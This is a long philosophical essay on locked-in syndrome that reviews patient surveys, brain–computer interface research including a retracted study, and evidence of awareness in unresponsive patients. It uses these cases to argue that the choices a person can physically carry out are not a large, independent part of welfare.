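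The sample was probably happier than locked-in patients in general. People who are miserable may be less inclined to answer a long questionnaire one blink at a time. Those who returned it but skipped the questions about quality of life had less education and more pain than those who answered them. Everyone belonged to an association, which suggests some contact with the outside world. Some respondents may also have given happier answers to spare the feelings of the person writing them down.

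Even if all 103 people outside the final sample were unhappy, which is surely too pessimistic, 47 of the 168, or 28%, would still be happy. The survey therefore doesn't show whether most locked-in people are happy, but it is good evidence that a substantial number say they are, which is enough for some philosophical purposes.

Of the 65, 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs. Happiness did not vary measurably with limb movement, but it was higher among people who had recovered speech, those who had been locked in for longer, and those without anxiety. The link with time may mean that people gradually adapt, or that unhappy patients die sooner, which would make the survivors look happier even if nobody's mood had improved.

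Separating these explanations requires following the same people over time. Rousseau and colleagues did this with members of the same French association, so their respondents probably overlap with Bruno's. They sent questionnaires to 197 people in 2007, and 67 replied, of whom 46 rated their lives on the same scale. The median was 1.5, and at least a quarter of the ratings were −3 or lower. In 2013 the researchers wrote to the 67 again and heard from 39. Among the 30 people who gave ratings in both years, life had got better for 11, stayed the same for 10 and got worse for 9. We would not expect this if everyone slowly adapted, but the respondents had already been locked in for about seven years at the start, and most of the adapting may have been over by then.

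Eleven of the 39 patients got physically worse between the surveys, for example by developing chronic pain or needing a new tube. Their average rating in 2013 was 0.8, against 1.6 for the rest. Rousseau and colleagues describe the two groups as no different, since a gap this size could easily be due to chance. But with so few people, a real and fairly large effect could also go undetected. Communication seemed to matter more. Patients who relied on a yes-no code gave their lives a median rating of 2, compared with 3 for those who didn't.

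The Polish ALS patients were less happy. Eleven of the 19 rated their lives above zero and eight below it, and about a quarter had clinically relevant depression. Yet the five who scored zero on a standard measure of physical function all gave positive ratings. Seventeen of the 19 were on invasive ventilation, through a tube in the windpipe, and all 17 said they would choose it again, although most of them had got it in an emergency. (Polish law gave them no way to stop it, and people may make their peace with what they can't change.)

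These patients were not typical either. The researchers contacted 103 carers, and 25 responded. ALS patients who live long enough to become locked in are also a small minority. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, a review of research on communication through brain activity, reports that more than 90% of ALS patients choose to die rather than have a breathing tube. The rest may be unusually keen to live or have unusually devoted families.

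Yoshiki and colleagues reviewed 13 studies from the three decades up to 2022 and found that most reported psychological well-being comparable to the questionnaire's norm or to a control group. Between 27% and 68% of patients, depending on the study, had thought about suicide or euthanasia. Both findings rest on very small samples. Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues (2019), in *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*, found ten people in eight years of a national register, four of whom took part in the questionnaires and interviews.

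None of these surveys can show how people with the complete form feel, because only people who could communicate, like everyone in Rousseau's sample, were able to answer.

### Whether thinking survives complete paralysis

Locked-in patients are not always cognitively intact, though doctors, including Bruno and colleagues, often describe them that way. Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome*, write of "variable cognitive function". *Multidisciplinary rehabilitation and eye tracker-assisted communication in locked-in syndrome* gives one reason: the damage sometimes extends beyond the brainstem into the cortex or the fibres connecting it. Some people with ALS also develop a form of dementia. The Polish researchers excluded anyone with obvious cognitive impairment, so their results apply to locked-in people with sound minds and don't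 show how many locked-in people have them.

Bauby's writing shows that a person can be locked in and still think as well as ever. There is also plenty of evidence that locked-in patients have feelings. In Rousseau's first survey, 44% of patients had chronic pain and 55% had anxiety or mood disorders. In all the surveys, patients' ratings range from misery to near the best time of their lives.

Complete paralysis may differ from less severe paralysis. Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, pooled results from 35 severely ill patients, 29 of them with ALS, whom researchers had trained to use a brain–computer interface, a system that detects brain activity and turns it into a signal, such as yes or no. The more paralysed patients did worse, but this correlation came entirely from seven who were completely locked in, none of whom could give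 even a yes or a no. Among the other patients, the degree of paralysis made no difference to performance.

In their subtitle, Kübler and Birbaumer ask whether this could be due to the "extinction of goal directed thinking". The term "extinction" comes from the psychology of learning, where a rat that has learnt to press a lever for food gradually stops if the food no longer comes. Perhaps wanting and planning also need an occasional reward. A healthy person who wants a drink can reach for the glass, and a woman with the classic form of the syndrome can at least spell out that she is thirsty. But nothing a completely locked-in person intends ever happens because he intended it, and after months or years he may stop forming intentions. In *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)*, Birbaumer and Hummel suggest that a "thought pump" deep in the brain may at least partly shut down.

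The hypothesis is ingenious, but seven failures are weak evidence for it. A patient may fail because he is asleep, exhausted or inattentive, because ALS has damaged his cortex, or because the interface looks for the wrong signal. It would also be a mistake to infer that someone who no longer makes plans no longer feels anything. He might still be in pain, or enjoy hearing his daughter's voice. (If so, he would be a purer test of choice-based theories than Bauby, who had a book to finish.)

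In 2017, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and three colleagues reported in the journal *PLOS Biology* that they had found a way to communicate with four completely locked-in people. Sensors on the scalp measured blood flow and electrical activity in the brain while the patients silently answered yes or no. PLOS, the journal's publisher, wrote at the time that the patients' answers had been overwhelmingly positive. Birbaumer hoped more people with ALS would now decide to live.

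Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at Birbaumer's university, reanalysed the published data and could not reproduce the result, as he explained in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). According to Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research*, an independent expert confirmed his findings. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which funded the work, found that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had committed scientific misconduct, including by failing to film the examinations in full and making false statements. The journal's editors withdrew the paper in December 2019. Their notice, *Retraction* (2019), records that the authors refused to sign it and stood by their data. Birbaumer sued the DFG, and the two sides settled in 2022 without a court ruling on the facts. The settlement ended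 the sanctions in January 2023 but otherwise left them largely intact.

The DFG judged only how these researchers had handled their data, not whether communication with completely locked-in people is possible. But the retraction means we cannot rely on the supposed direct testimony from such people that they were content.

The best evidence now comes from the German man with ALS. He last communicated through recordings of his eye movements in February 2019, and in March surgeons implanted two grids of 64 electrodes each in the areas of his brain that control movement. Chaudhary and colleagues first asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, and found no signal they could use. On day 86 they instead played him a tone whose pitch followed the firing of a few of his nerve cells, and asked him to make it rise or fall. Within two weeks he could match a target pitch. To spell,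 he listened to a synthetic voice offering groups of letters and then single letters, and held the tone high for yes or low for no.

In practice rounds before spelling, he hit the right tone in 86.6% of 5,700 trials. The researchers checked that he could copy words, and he correctly spelt his own name and those of his wife and son. They tried the speller with him on 107 days over about a year, and on 44 of them he produced text that three independent readers found intelligible. He averaged about one letter a minute, so asking for a beer, which he had through his feeding tube, would have taken nearly twenty minutes. He also asked for soup with meat, for an album by the band Tool, and for his head to be higher when visitors came. He told his son that he loved him and invited him to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*. He wanted the software to let him save whole phrases. On day 462 he wrote that his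 greatest wish was for a new bed and to come along to the barbecue the next day.

Several of these messages are plans, so if he was completely locked in, complete paralysis does not always end a person's goals. But he may not have been completely locked in. When the researchers averaged many recordings of his eyes, they could still detect a difference between yes and no, though it was too unreliable to use. He had also gone only a few months without being able to communicate before he learnt to control the tone, and his planning might have faded if nobody had answered him for five years. His 63 days of unintelligible spelling have several possible explanations, including poor attention and brain changes caused by the disease or by the lack of feedback from his muscles.

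Another reason for caution is that Birbaumer and Chaudhary are among the authors. The misconduct finding concerned different data, and it is hard to see how noise could produce requests for goulash soup, but a replication by an unconnected team would be welcome. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* offers some support. It reports on three people with advanced ALS who controlled an interface by responding to flickering lights. One of them became completely locked in during the 27-month study and could still operate the interface and answer yes-no questions. That patient, too, had learnt to use the system beforehand and never had to go for long without a reply. So there is no good evidence that goal-directed thinking must fade in complete paralysis, but nobody has ruled out that it fades in people left with no means of communication.

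### Awareness in patients who seem unconscious

Some people with severe brain injuries do not respond when a doctor asks them to squeeze a hand or look up, yet their brain activity shows that they are following instructions. This is called cognitive motor dissociation. To detect it, researchers may ask the patient to imagine playing tennis, and then to stop, while recording the patient's brain activity with a scanner or scalp electrodes. If the expected areas become active at the right times, the patient has presumably understood the request and complied. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes this from cases in which the brain merely reacts to speech, which may happen without consciousness.

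*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports a large six-centre study of 241 adults who showed no visible response to commands. Sixty of them (25%) responded in their brain activity. Just over half of these 60 already had a diagnosis that implies some consciousness, for example because they followed things with their eyes. The patients were also not a random sample, and the share who responded varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The study therefore does not show that a quarter of all patients whom doctors consider unconscious are aware.

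However, the test misses many people. Bodien and colleagues also tried it on 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke, and only 43 (38%) passed. A patient who fails may therefore still be able to understand and follow commands, and the same may be true of the seven people who could not work Kübler and Birbaumer's interfaces.

Like completely locked-in patients, people with cognitive motor dissociation can do something on purpose without moving. But their injuries are often much more widespread, and following one instruction for a few minutes reveals little about what else they can think or feel. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites the French surveys in discussing how well the lives of such patients might go. The comparison is shaky. The people in those surveys could all report how they were, and more than half of Bruno's respondents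 had some speech. In Rousseau's study, patients who could communicate only through a yes-no code were less satisfied than the others, and people whose awareness shows up only in a scanner lack even that code.

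## The argument from locked-in syndrome

People whose awareness shows up only in a scanner can tell us very little about their lives. Bauby could tell us a great deal. He had almost no power to act, yet he kept his sense of humour, his love for his son and his opinions about his condition. Even one person like him is enough to start an argument about choice. It has two premises:

1. If a patient's feelings, desires and judgements are unimpaired, things can matter to her as much as to anyone.
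2. If the choices a being can physically carry out made up a large, independent part of welfare, much less could matter to her.

It follows that such choices are not a large, independent part of welfare. Either choice adds little to welfare, or the choices that matter do not depend on physical ability.

The argument doesn't show that choice adds little to welfare. Someone who thinks welfare consists entirely in getting what one chooses can accept both premises if they count hypothetical choices, such as what the patient would choose if she could move. To conclude that choice is worthless, one would need a separate reason to reject hypothetical choices, and also a reason to think that choice adds nothing rather than a little.

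The word "independent" is important too, because the argument is aimed at theories on which choice adds something beyond longing. If getting what one chose were good only because people choose what they long for, a patient who longed for a walk but couldn't choose one would have just as much to gain from somebody taking her out.

### A formula for the welfare range

Let the welfare range of an able-bodied adult be 1. Suppose choice contributes a share w of it and everything else contributes 1 − w. A locked-in patient keeps everything else but only a fraction k of what choice contributes. Her range is then (1 − w) + wk, or 1 − w(1 − k).

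Suppose, again only for illustration, that she can carry out one choice for every fifty that other people can, so k is 0.02. Her range is then 0.51 of the normal range if choice makes up half of the normal range, 0.951 if choice makes up a twentieth, and 0.02 if welfare consists only of choice.

Suppose a charity can turn the worst possible month into the best possible month, either for the patient or for her able-bodied neighbour. If her welfare range is 0.51 and equal amounts of welfare count equally, helping the neighbour would do almost twice as much good. That is very hard to believe about someone who can be just as terrified, delighted or lonely as he can. But nobody's intuitions are precise enough to tell a range of 0.951 from 1. If we are confident only that her range is at least 90% of normal, choice could still make up about a tenth of the normal range. The argument is therefore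 much better at ruling out a large role for choice than a small one.

The formula assumes that the parts of welfare add up. One could instead hold that choice multiplies the value of other things, so that a pleasure people chose is worth twice as much to them as one they did not choose. A patient's range would then shrink even if her pleasures were as intense as before. Anyone who found 0.51 implausible should find this result implausible for the same reason.

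### Whether the argument begs the question

A defender of choice will notice that the argument simply assumes that three of the four types of subjective welfare are enough. If choice is a fourth part of welfare, someone who loses it has less at stake, whatever else she keeps, so to assert that just as much can matter to her is to deny that choice is important.

The claim does deny something that the choice-based theory implies, but so does every counterexample to a theory. Its force depends on whether people find it believable before they have taken a side, and to some extent they do. Few readers who learn that Bauby could no longer touch his son will think that his son had come to matter less to him. But this intuition is about one thing in Bauby's life, while a welfare range concerns everything that could go well or badly for him. A defender of choice can agree that Bauby loved his son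 as much as ever and add that he had mostly lost something else, the chance to get what he chose.

The intuition may also have another source. Saying that a disabled woman's range is 0.51 sounds like saying that she counts for half a person, and decent people recoil from that. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because beings with different ranges can have the same moral status, but our intuitions may not distinguish range from status. We can avoid this problem by comparing one man with himself, since nobody's equality with anybody else is then at issue. It still seems that not much less could go well or badly for Bauby in 1996, after the stroke, than in 1994, or at least that his range had not fallen by anything like half, though perhaps we are a little less sure.

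The bottom of the range supports the premise better than the top does. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes the case of Tony Nicklinson, who had been locked in for more than six years when he asked the High Court of England and Wales in 2012 for the right to die. He called his condition "a living nightmare", and it was so terrible because so much still mattered to him. But if only choices that he could carry out affected his welfare, his paralysis would have protected him. He couldn't try to walk out of the room and fail, so staying in it wouldn't have thwarted any choice. With a range of 0.02, the worst that could happen to him would be about a fiftieth as bad as the worst that could happen to his judges, which is absurd.

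A more moderate defender, who also counts pain and misery, avoids most of the absurdity. But she still has to say that Nicklinson became less vulnerable in one respect when he lost nearly all his power to act, and that seems to get the effect of paralysis backwards.

### How much can matter and how well life goes

Some people reject the claim that as much can matter to a locked-in patient as to anyone else because they confuse it with the claim that her life is as good as anyone's. If human welfare runs from −50 to 50, someone with the full range may be at −40, and so be much worse off than someone who is at 5 on a range that runs only from −5 to 5.

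Shepherd (2018), in *Disabilities and wellbeing*, argues that locked-in syndrome makes people worse off, and not only because others treat them badly. He agrees with Elizabeth Barnes that some disabilities are a "mere difference", which makes a life neither better nor worse overall. He thinks this is true of deafness, blindness and the loss of a limb, because people can get the good things in life in many ways. Following Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman, he compares these disabilities to illiteracy. Reading is valuable, but there is little reason to think that the best lives of our illiterate ancestors were worse than the best lives today.

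Locked-in syndrome removes too many options at once. Shepherd explains the difference in terms of what he calls control over one's situation, which people have if they can direct their attention and thoughts, regulate their moods, seek out good experiences and avoid bad ones, and carry out their intentions in the world. Devices and carers can extend this control, but almost total paralysis takes away much of it.

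Shepherd takes part of his evidence from the survey by Bruno and colleagues. Only five of the 65 patients gave their lives the top rating of +5, and he infers that the vast majority rated their lives lower than before the injury. That doesn't quite follow, because +5 stood for the best period before the stroke, and most healthy people would also say that this year is not the best they have known. The factors associated with higher ratings, such as being able to move around the community and take part in hobbies, give him better evidence. Patients who felt able to deal with events were also happier, but this may be because happy people feel more able to deal with them.

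Shepherd is probably right that the syndrome is bad for people, but this does not count against the argument. Control, as he describes it, is largely a means of getting other things. A woman who can summon a nurse gets relief from pain, and one who can operate a wheelchair gets to see her friends. Wasserman suggested to him a condition that fills most of a person's waking life with ecstatic reveries she can't control. Shepherd replies that this would deprive her of many richer and more complex positive experiences. A hedonist could give the same reply, as could someone who thinks carrying out choices has no value of its own.

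He also compares locked-in patients with people in a minimally conscious state, who show only slight and inconsistent signs of awareness after a severe brain injury. These people lack normal attention, memory, imagination and reasoning, and so lose much of ordinary emotional and social life. Locked-in patients can keep much of that life with proper care. In terms of welfare ranges, it is natural to say that the minimally conscious person's range has narrowed, while the locked-in person is lower down in a range much the same as before. Shepherd does not put it this way, but he thinks control over one's inner life matters more than control over one's body. He even concedes that locked-in syndrome might be a mere difference in an ideal society. If so, other people and better equipment could make up for nearly everything lost to paralysis.

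### Choosing without moving

Ines, an imaginary translator with the classic form of the syndrome, can hardly move, but she may be able to carry out more choices than it seems, because choosing is not the same as moving. In *Mental Action*, Peacocke gives examples of things that people can do with their minds alone, such as adding 67 and 78, recalling their last birthday party, imagining their room in another layout or deciding to go to the park. People who do these things intentionally are acting, whereas a tickle in the throat or a song stuck in one's head just happens. Ines can perform all the mental acts that Peacocke lists. Bauby did something much harder when he composed and memorised whole passages of his book.

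In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Action*, Young quotes Wittgenstein's question about what remains of raising an arm once we set aside the arm's upward movement. When Ines tries to wave to her daughter and nothing happens, her decision to wave and her attempt do seem to remain. If choosing consists of deciding and trying, paralysis removes no part of it.

Shepherd mentions the reverse case, akinetic mutism, in which people can move but may lie unresponsive for hours. Someone else may get them to play cards, but left to themselves they do nothing, apparently because they form no intentions. They have lost something much closer to choice than Ines has.

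How much choice Ines keeps depends on what we count as a choice, and philosophers disagree about how much of our thinking is something we do. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, Galen Strawson claims that the notion of mental action applies only in very limited cases, and Andrei Buckareff finds his account too restrictive. Storrs McCall argues that deciding is an action, whereas Pamela Hieronymi holds that forming an intention is less than voluntary. A decision that Ines cannot act on may not be a choice if Hieronymi is right and choices must be under voluntary control, but it is one if deciding for conscious reasons is enough. The invented figures below show how much difference this could make.

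| What we count | Share of her choices that Ines keeps (k) | Her range if w = 0.5 | Her range if w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only acts of her own body | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.951 |
| Also requests that her carer fulfils | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.960 |
| Also decisions about what to think, recall and imagine | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

If we count as in the last row, choice could make up half of welfare and Ines would still have nearly as much at stake as anyone. That is a real gap in the argument. But a theory on which half of welfare consisted in choices, most of them about what to think, would be odd. Ines can decide to picture the sea and succeed at once, which may be pleasant, but people who value getting what they choose usually mean things like where they live and what they do all day.

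Ines spells out a request to have the window open, and her carer opens it. If this counts as getting what she chose, it is hard to see why her asking should matter. Somebody could also open the window because he guessed what she wanted, or because he was hot. Once we count every outcome that matches her choices, no matter who brings it about, the best and worst that can happen to her no longer depend on what her body can do. A defender who counts outcomes this way has accepted the argument's conclusion and taken the option of making choice independent of bodily power.

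People outside philosophy also confuse choosing with being able to tell others what one has chosen. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* warns that the ability to communicate is often conflated with the ability to be an autonomous agent. A Swedish psychiatrist quoted in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* wondered whether locked-in patients have autonomy and answered, "I don't know. It presupposes a communicative ability as well." This is understandable, because a doctor who needs a patient's consent can't use a decision that nobody can find out about. But a patient who decides to refuse an operation has made a choice, even if her eyes are too tired to spell it out until morning.

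It is hard to find out whether someone who can't signal at all is choosing. Her brain activity after she is told to imagine tennis may not settle the question, because she might be imagining it on purpose or the word might have brought the image to mind without her intending it. If the activity starts and stops on request several times, it is more likely that she is doing it on purpose, but we are still inferring an intention from the pattern of activity.

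### Many small choices or one large one

The figure of 0.02 for the value of Ines's remaining choices also assumes that every choice is worth the same. But most of the choices that able-bodied people make are trivial, such as which sock to put on first, while a locked-in person may make some of the most serious choices there are. In a Dutch intensive care unit, one locked-in patient wished to live for as long as possible and another asked the doctors to end their life. The doctors respected both wishes. When Nicklinson lost his case, he refused food for nearly a week and died. A great deal was at stake in his refusal, even though he made few other choices that week.

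So one might hold that the range depends on how much is at stake in the most important choice a being can make, not on how many choices it can carry out. Someone who can answer yes or no can decide whether to go on living, and hardly anything could matter more to her. On this view, k is close to 1 for most locked-in people, so a theory that gives choice a large role does not imply that less can matter to them.

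This is plausible up to a point. People with fewer options often care more about the ones they have. Danny Furlong, who lives with the syndrome, has written that it removed nearly all of life's demands and pursuits, and that he became less self-centred and much more invested in other people. He doesn't sound like someone with a fraction of a life. However, the change he describes is in his concern for others, which is a matter of feeling and judgement. It is less clear that choice itself can be worth the same no matter how little of it there is. Suppose a woman could decide once a year whether to continue her treatment, and could decide nothing else. If getting what one chooses is good in itself, she surely gets much less of this good than her neighbours do, even if her yearly decision is as important as any of theirs.

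To avoid the difficulty, we could consider a patient who can't even answer yes or no. She carries out no choices, so k is zero for her if only outward choices count. But she can't tell us whether her feelings and judgements are unimpaired, and some have suggested, without proof, that goal-directed thinking fades in people like her. We therefore know less about the inner lives of these patients, who would otherwise best support the argument, than about those of patients who can still make important choices.

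This doesn't defeat the argument, which concerns only what would be true if the patient's mind were intact. We can suppose that Ines, whose mind is intact, loses her eye movements on a Friday, regains them on Monday, and then reports having spent the weekend worrying about her daughter and enjoying the rain on the roof. It is hard to believe that much less could have gone well or badly for her that weekend than before. But this is a thought experiment, and it doesn't have the authority of a real case.

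### What real patients can add

Philosophers who study what makes someone the same person over time used to rely on thought experiments about brain transplants and faulty teleporters. Some now prefer real medical conditions, because people can easily think they can imagine something when they don't know the facts that would make it impossible. These philosophers have hoped to learn a great deal from locked-in syndrome in particular, but there are reasons to doubt that they can learn so much from it.

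How others treat a patient greatly affects how well she lives, but it doesn't follow that she is a person only as long as others recognise her as one. Visitors who talk about Ines in front of her as if she were deaf may humiliate her, which they could not do if she had stopped being a person. A hermit, likewise, is still a person when he is alone in his cave.

The argument about choice is more modest, but what patients say is open to interpretation here too. Kevin Weller, another patient in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, felt "unimaginable grief" for "the old me", yet he is happy and wants to live as long as possible. A hedonist will point to his happiness, and a defender of choice will say that he grieved for a man who could do things. Nick Chisholm, who is also locked in, calls his existence "incredibly lonely" and sometimes wishes he had not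 survived, but is glad to be alive most of the time. Neither man was talking about theories of welfare, so it would be unwise to treat what either said as support for one.

Asking patients directly would not be easy. Marie-Christine Nizzi and colleagues had locked-in people blink to show how far they agreed with statements such as "I am still the same person" and "I have changed". A woman who agrees that she has changed may mean only that she has become more patient. If we asked her whether things can matter to her as much as before, she might think we meant how strongly she cares, how many things she cares about, or how much she still has to gain and lose. An interviewer could ask further questions to find out what she meant, but that takes a long time with someone who answers one letter at a time.

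People who can move also shouldn't rely too much on imagining being unable to. They tend to picture their horror at waking up paralysed and overlook how people adapt, which is one reason they expect patients to be unhappier than many say they are. This is mainly a reason to distrust the thought that not much can matter to someone who is almost completely paralysed, but it should also make able-bodied philosophers less confident in claiming to know that nothing about the range has changed.

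Real patients such as Bauby show that someone can have a rich inner life with very little power to act, which an invented being could not show. If Bauby were a character in a thought experiment, one could suspect that such a life was impossible, just as it is hard to be sure that anyone could be a Vulcan.

### Comparing how strongly two beings choose

If getting what one chooses is good in itself, some choices must be worth more than others, and defenders of this view need a way to measure how much each is worth. Locked-in syndrome helps test any such measure. If as much can matter to Ines, who has the syndrome, as to anyone else, a measure that implies she has hardly anything at stake must be wrong.

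Counting the choices Ines carries out fails this test, and so does measuring their effects on the world. Both understate how much her choices matter. A man with an excavator changes more in an hour than she does in a year. Measuring effort fails because it overstates how much some choices matter. The German patient who spelt with a tone needed nearly twenty minutes to ask for a beer, which takes most people about two seconds. If effort were the measure, his beer would have mattered to him hundreds of times as much as theirs did to them.

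Rankings do better, because Ines can order everything that might happen to her just as well as an able-bodied person can. We can find out how much more she prefers one outcome to another by offering her gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between an ordinary evening for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of a visit from her daughter and a 40% chance of a night in pain. In her preferences, the ordinary evening must then lie 60% of the way from the night in pain to the visit. Paul, who is able-bodied and also has a daughter, would need an 80% chance of the visit to be indifferent.

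Any numbers that fit these choices will do. We can multiply all of Ines's numbers by a positive constant and add or subtract any constant, and they will still describe the same preferences.

| | Night in pain | Ordinary evening | Daughter's visit | Distance from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ines, multiplied by 10 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Ines, multiplied by 0.2, minus 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
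| Paul | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Depending on the row, Ines has as much at stake as Paul, ten times as much, or a fifth as much. No choice between gambles that either of them could make would show which row is right. Rankings and gambles imply nothing about how much matters to one person compared with another, and that is the only reason they do not imply that less can matter to a paralysed person.

We could fix the scale by giving everybody's worst outcome the value 0 and everybody's best outcome the value 1. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that people who believe welfare is the satisfaction of preferences must use this scale, at least where preferences have a top and a bottom. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can have less preference satisfaction than the other.

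This rule gives Ines the same range as Paul, but it would also give that range to any being that prefers some things to others, including a snail with a few faint preferences. It also has the strange consequence, which Hausman accepts, that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off than people who aren't. If Ines reads about a new implant and begins to imagine dancing at her daughter's wedding, the top of her scale moves up, and her ordinary evening may fall from 0.6 to 0.3 although nothing about the evening has changed. Hausman takes the rule's implausible results as a reason to give up the idea that welfare is preference satisfaction. Ruth Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply that borrows his title, thinks he fails to show that the rule is the only option. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable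 comparisons would also count against other plausible theories.

One alternative is to number each person's options from the bottom of the ranking and compare the numbers. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, mention this as an approach worth pursuing, but Hausman has a good objection. The number of options below the ordinary evening depends on how finely we divide them. If Ines starts to distinguish a night in pain with the lamp on from one with the lamp off, her evening moves up a place. Once we include gambles, there are infinitely many options below it.

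Another idea, which goes back to Harsanyi, is to ask people to compare whole positions. Would you rather be Ines, with her preferences and a visit from her daughter, or Paul, with his preferences and an ordinary evening? Greaves and Lederman think this question makes sense but will not give us the comparisons we need, because rational and well-informed people with different values may answer it differently. We would then have to override what some people prefer about their own lives, or say that very many lives can't be compared. We could instead insist that fully rational people would agree because their preferences would match the truth about who is better off, but then we couldn't use their preferences to explain that truth.

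A further problem in Ines's case is that most able-bodied people would dread being her, and their dread is poor evidence of how much she has at stake. Preferences about being her are also no use to someone who wants to use choice as the measure, because nobody can choose to be somebody else. Greaves and Lederman point out that a preference in the everyday sense need not be a disposition to choose. They cite Kenneth Arrow's example of a sick person who would prefer to be well but can do nothing about it.

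Finally, it may be a basic fact that some people want things more than others do, as when one child wants a second scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. Greaves and Lederman think this idea deserves more attention than it has had. It fits Ines well, because she may want her daughter to visit as much as anybody has ever wanted anything. But the natural explanation of why the girl's desire is stronger than her brother's is that the ice cream appeals to her more, or that she can't take her eyes off it. This explanation lets us compare people by the strength of their felt desires, but not by what they choose.

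Judgements are no easier to compare. A surgeon proud of the lives she has saved and a monk proud of having kept his vows may each think their own life has gone far better than the other's. So the difficulty of comparison isn't a reason to think judgements matter more than choices.

Whether choice and other goods can be measured on a common scale affects the argument from locked-in syndrome. We can say that choice makes up half of the welfare range only if we can compare the value of getting what one chose with the value of, say, an hour without pain. Without a common scale, neither "half" nor "a large part" has a clear meaning. A defender of choice could then refuse to put any figure on w, and the formula would no longer apply to her theory. But she would also have to stop claiming that Paul has more at stake than Ines because he can carry out more of his choices.

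## What a being would choose if its body allowed it

Ines may long for a visit from her daughter, but she can't phone to ask for one. A choice-based theory can still take account of this longing if it counts what Ines would choose if her body allowed it. Idealising for ability in this way means imagining that a being has more power to act but the same mind. The fraction k in the formula for the welfare range then rises to 1, and the argument from locked-in syndrome no longer works. But we still have to know how much power to give Ines, and which facts about her now determine how she would use it.

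### How much power to add

The smallest addition would be a machine that detects Ines's intentions and carries them out, for example by turning off the lamp when she decides to have it off. (The implant that let the German patient spell with a tone works similarly, but very slowly.) The machine would alter her mind very little, but it would miss some of what she wants, because people seldom intend what they believe they can't do. Ines would love to walk to the bakery, but she no longer intends to. If a completely paralysed man had stopped forming intentions, the machine would detect nothing, even if he were in terrible pain.

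We could let Ines get used to the machine until she starts making bigger plans, but that would change what she believes and intends as well as what she can do. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, thinks this sort of difference is important. He holds that paralysed people are still disposed to act, because anyone disposed to try is disposed to act, and that part of their frustration comes from having dispositions that lead to nothing. But he denies that someone is already disposed to do a thing just because he would do it if he came to believe it would work. Such a person is only disposed to acquire the disposition.

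By that test, a man who woke up paralysed yesterday and keeps trying to sit up is disposed to sit up. Ines is not, because she gave up trying years ago, knowing it was useless. Milligan wants to use dispositions to tell people's characters apart, and he may well be right about them. But it would be very strange if less could matter to Ines than to the newly paralysed man just because she knows better what her muscles will do. A theory of welfare should count what she would do if she knew that her body would respond.

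Perhaps we should imagine instead that Ines can move normally and knows it. People usually mean this when they say that she would if she could, and it gives her exactly Paul's powers. But Paul, too, cares about much more than he can control. He wants his father's tumour to be benign, for example. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, mentions spectator sports and the weather as the standard examples of things people want without believing they can influence them. If the limits of Ines's body shouldn't restrict what can matter to her, it is hard to see why the limits of Paul's should restrict what can matter to him. Nor is it clear why the normal human body should be the standard, since Paul would not have more at stake if most people could fly.

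That suggests removing the limits and asking what each of them would choose if they could bring about anything. Paul would choose a benign tumour, so this version counts his wish. But it faces a problem similar to one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) discusses for the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. Someone may want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does, or want never to have been born, or want pi to be a rational number. It is not clear what choosing any of these would involve. One could answer that they are idle wishes and not real desires, which is plausible for pi but much less so for a person who wishes she had never been born.

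Using power to get something can also spoil it. Roughley describes a mother who wants her child to apologise without any prompting from her. If she used unlimited power to make the child apologise, she would not get what she wanted. Milligan imagines a man whose friend has written a paper arguing that some strange stuff on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants the stuff to be water because he wants his friend to be right. With unlimited power he could turn it into water, but presumably he hopes that his friend has discovered something, not that the stuff will change to match the paper.

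We can handle most of these cases by offering a choice between complete histories of the world. We show the mother one history in which her child apologises unprompted and one in which he never does, and ask her to pick, without giving her any power over him. She will pick the first. This is probably the best version of unlimited options, and it also works for tumours and football matches. However, it keeps very little of what we ordinarily mean by choosing. The mother makes no plan, controls nothing and carries nothing out. She only indicates which history she prefers, and she seems to have had that preference before we asked.

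### A better spelling device

All these versions also run into what Shope (1978) called the conditional fallacy. He found it mostly in theories of knowledge, but also in ethics, including in John Rawls's definition of "good". Roughly, the mistake is to define how things are by what would happen under some condition, while forgetting that the condition might change the thing being defined. Suppose somebody defined a dark room as one that would look dark if we switched on the lamp. Then no room with a working lamp would count as dark, because switching on the lamp would light it.

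Ines spells with her eyes, using a device that loses track of them when she is tired. She has read about a better one and very much wants it, because she could then talk to her daughter in the evenings. According to the theory, whether the new device is good for her depends on whether she would choose it if she could move normally. But if she could move normally, she would speak, so she would have no use for a spelling device and wouldn't choose one. The theory therefore implies that the new device would not benefit her.

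The theory also makes the opposite mistake. If Ines could move, she would choose a pair of running shoes. But she wouldn't necessarily benefit now if somebody put a pair by her bed.

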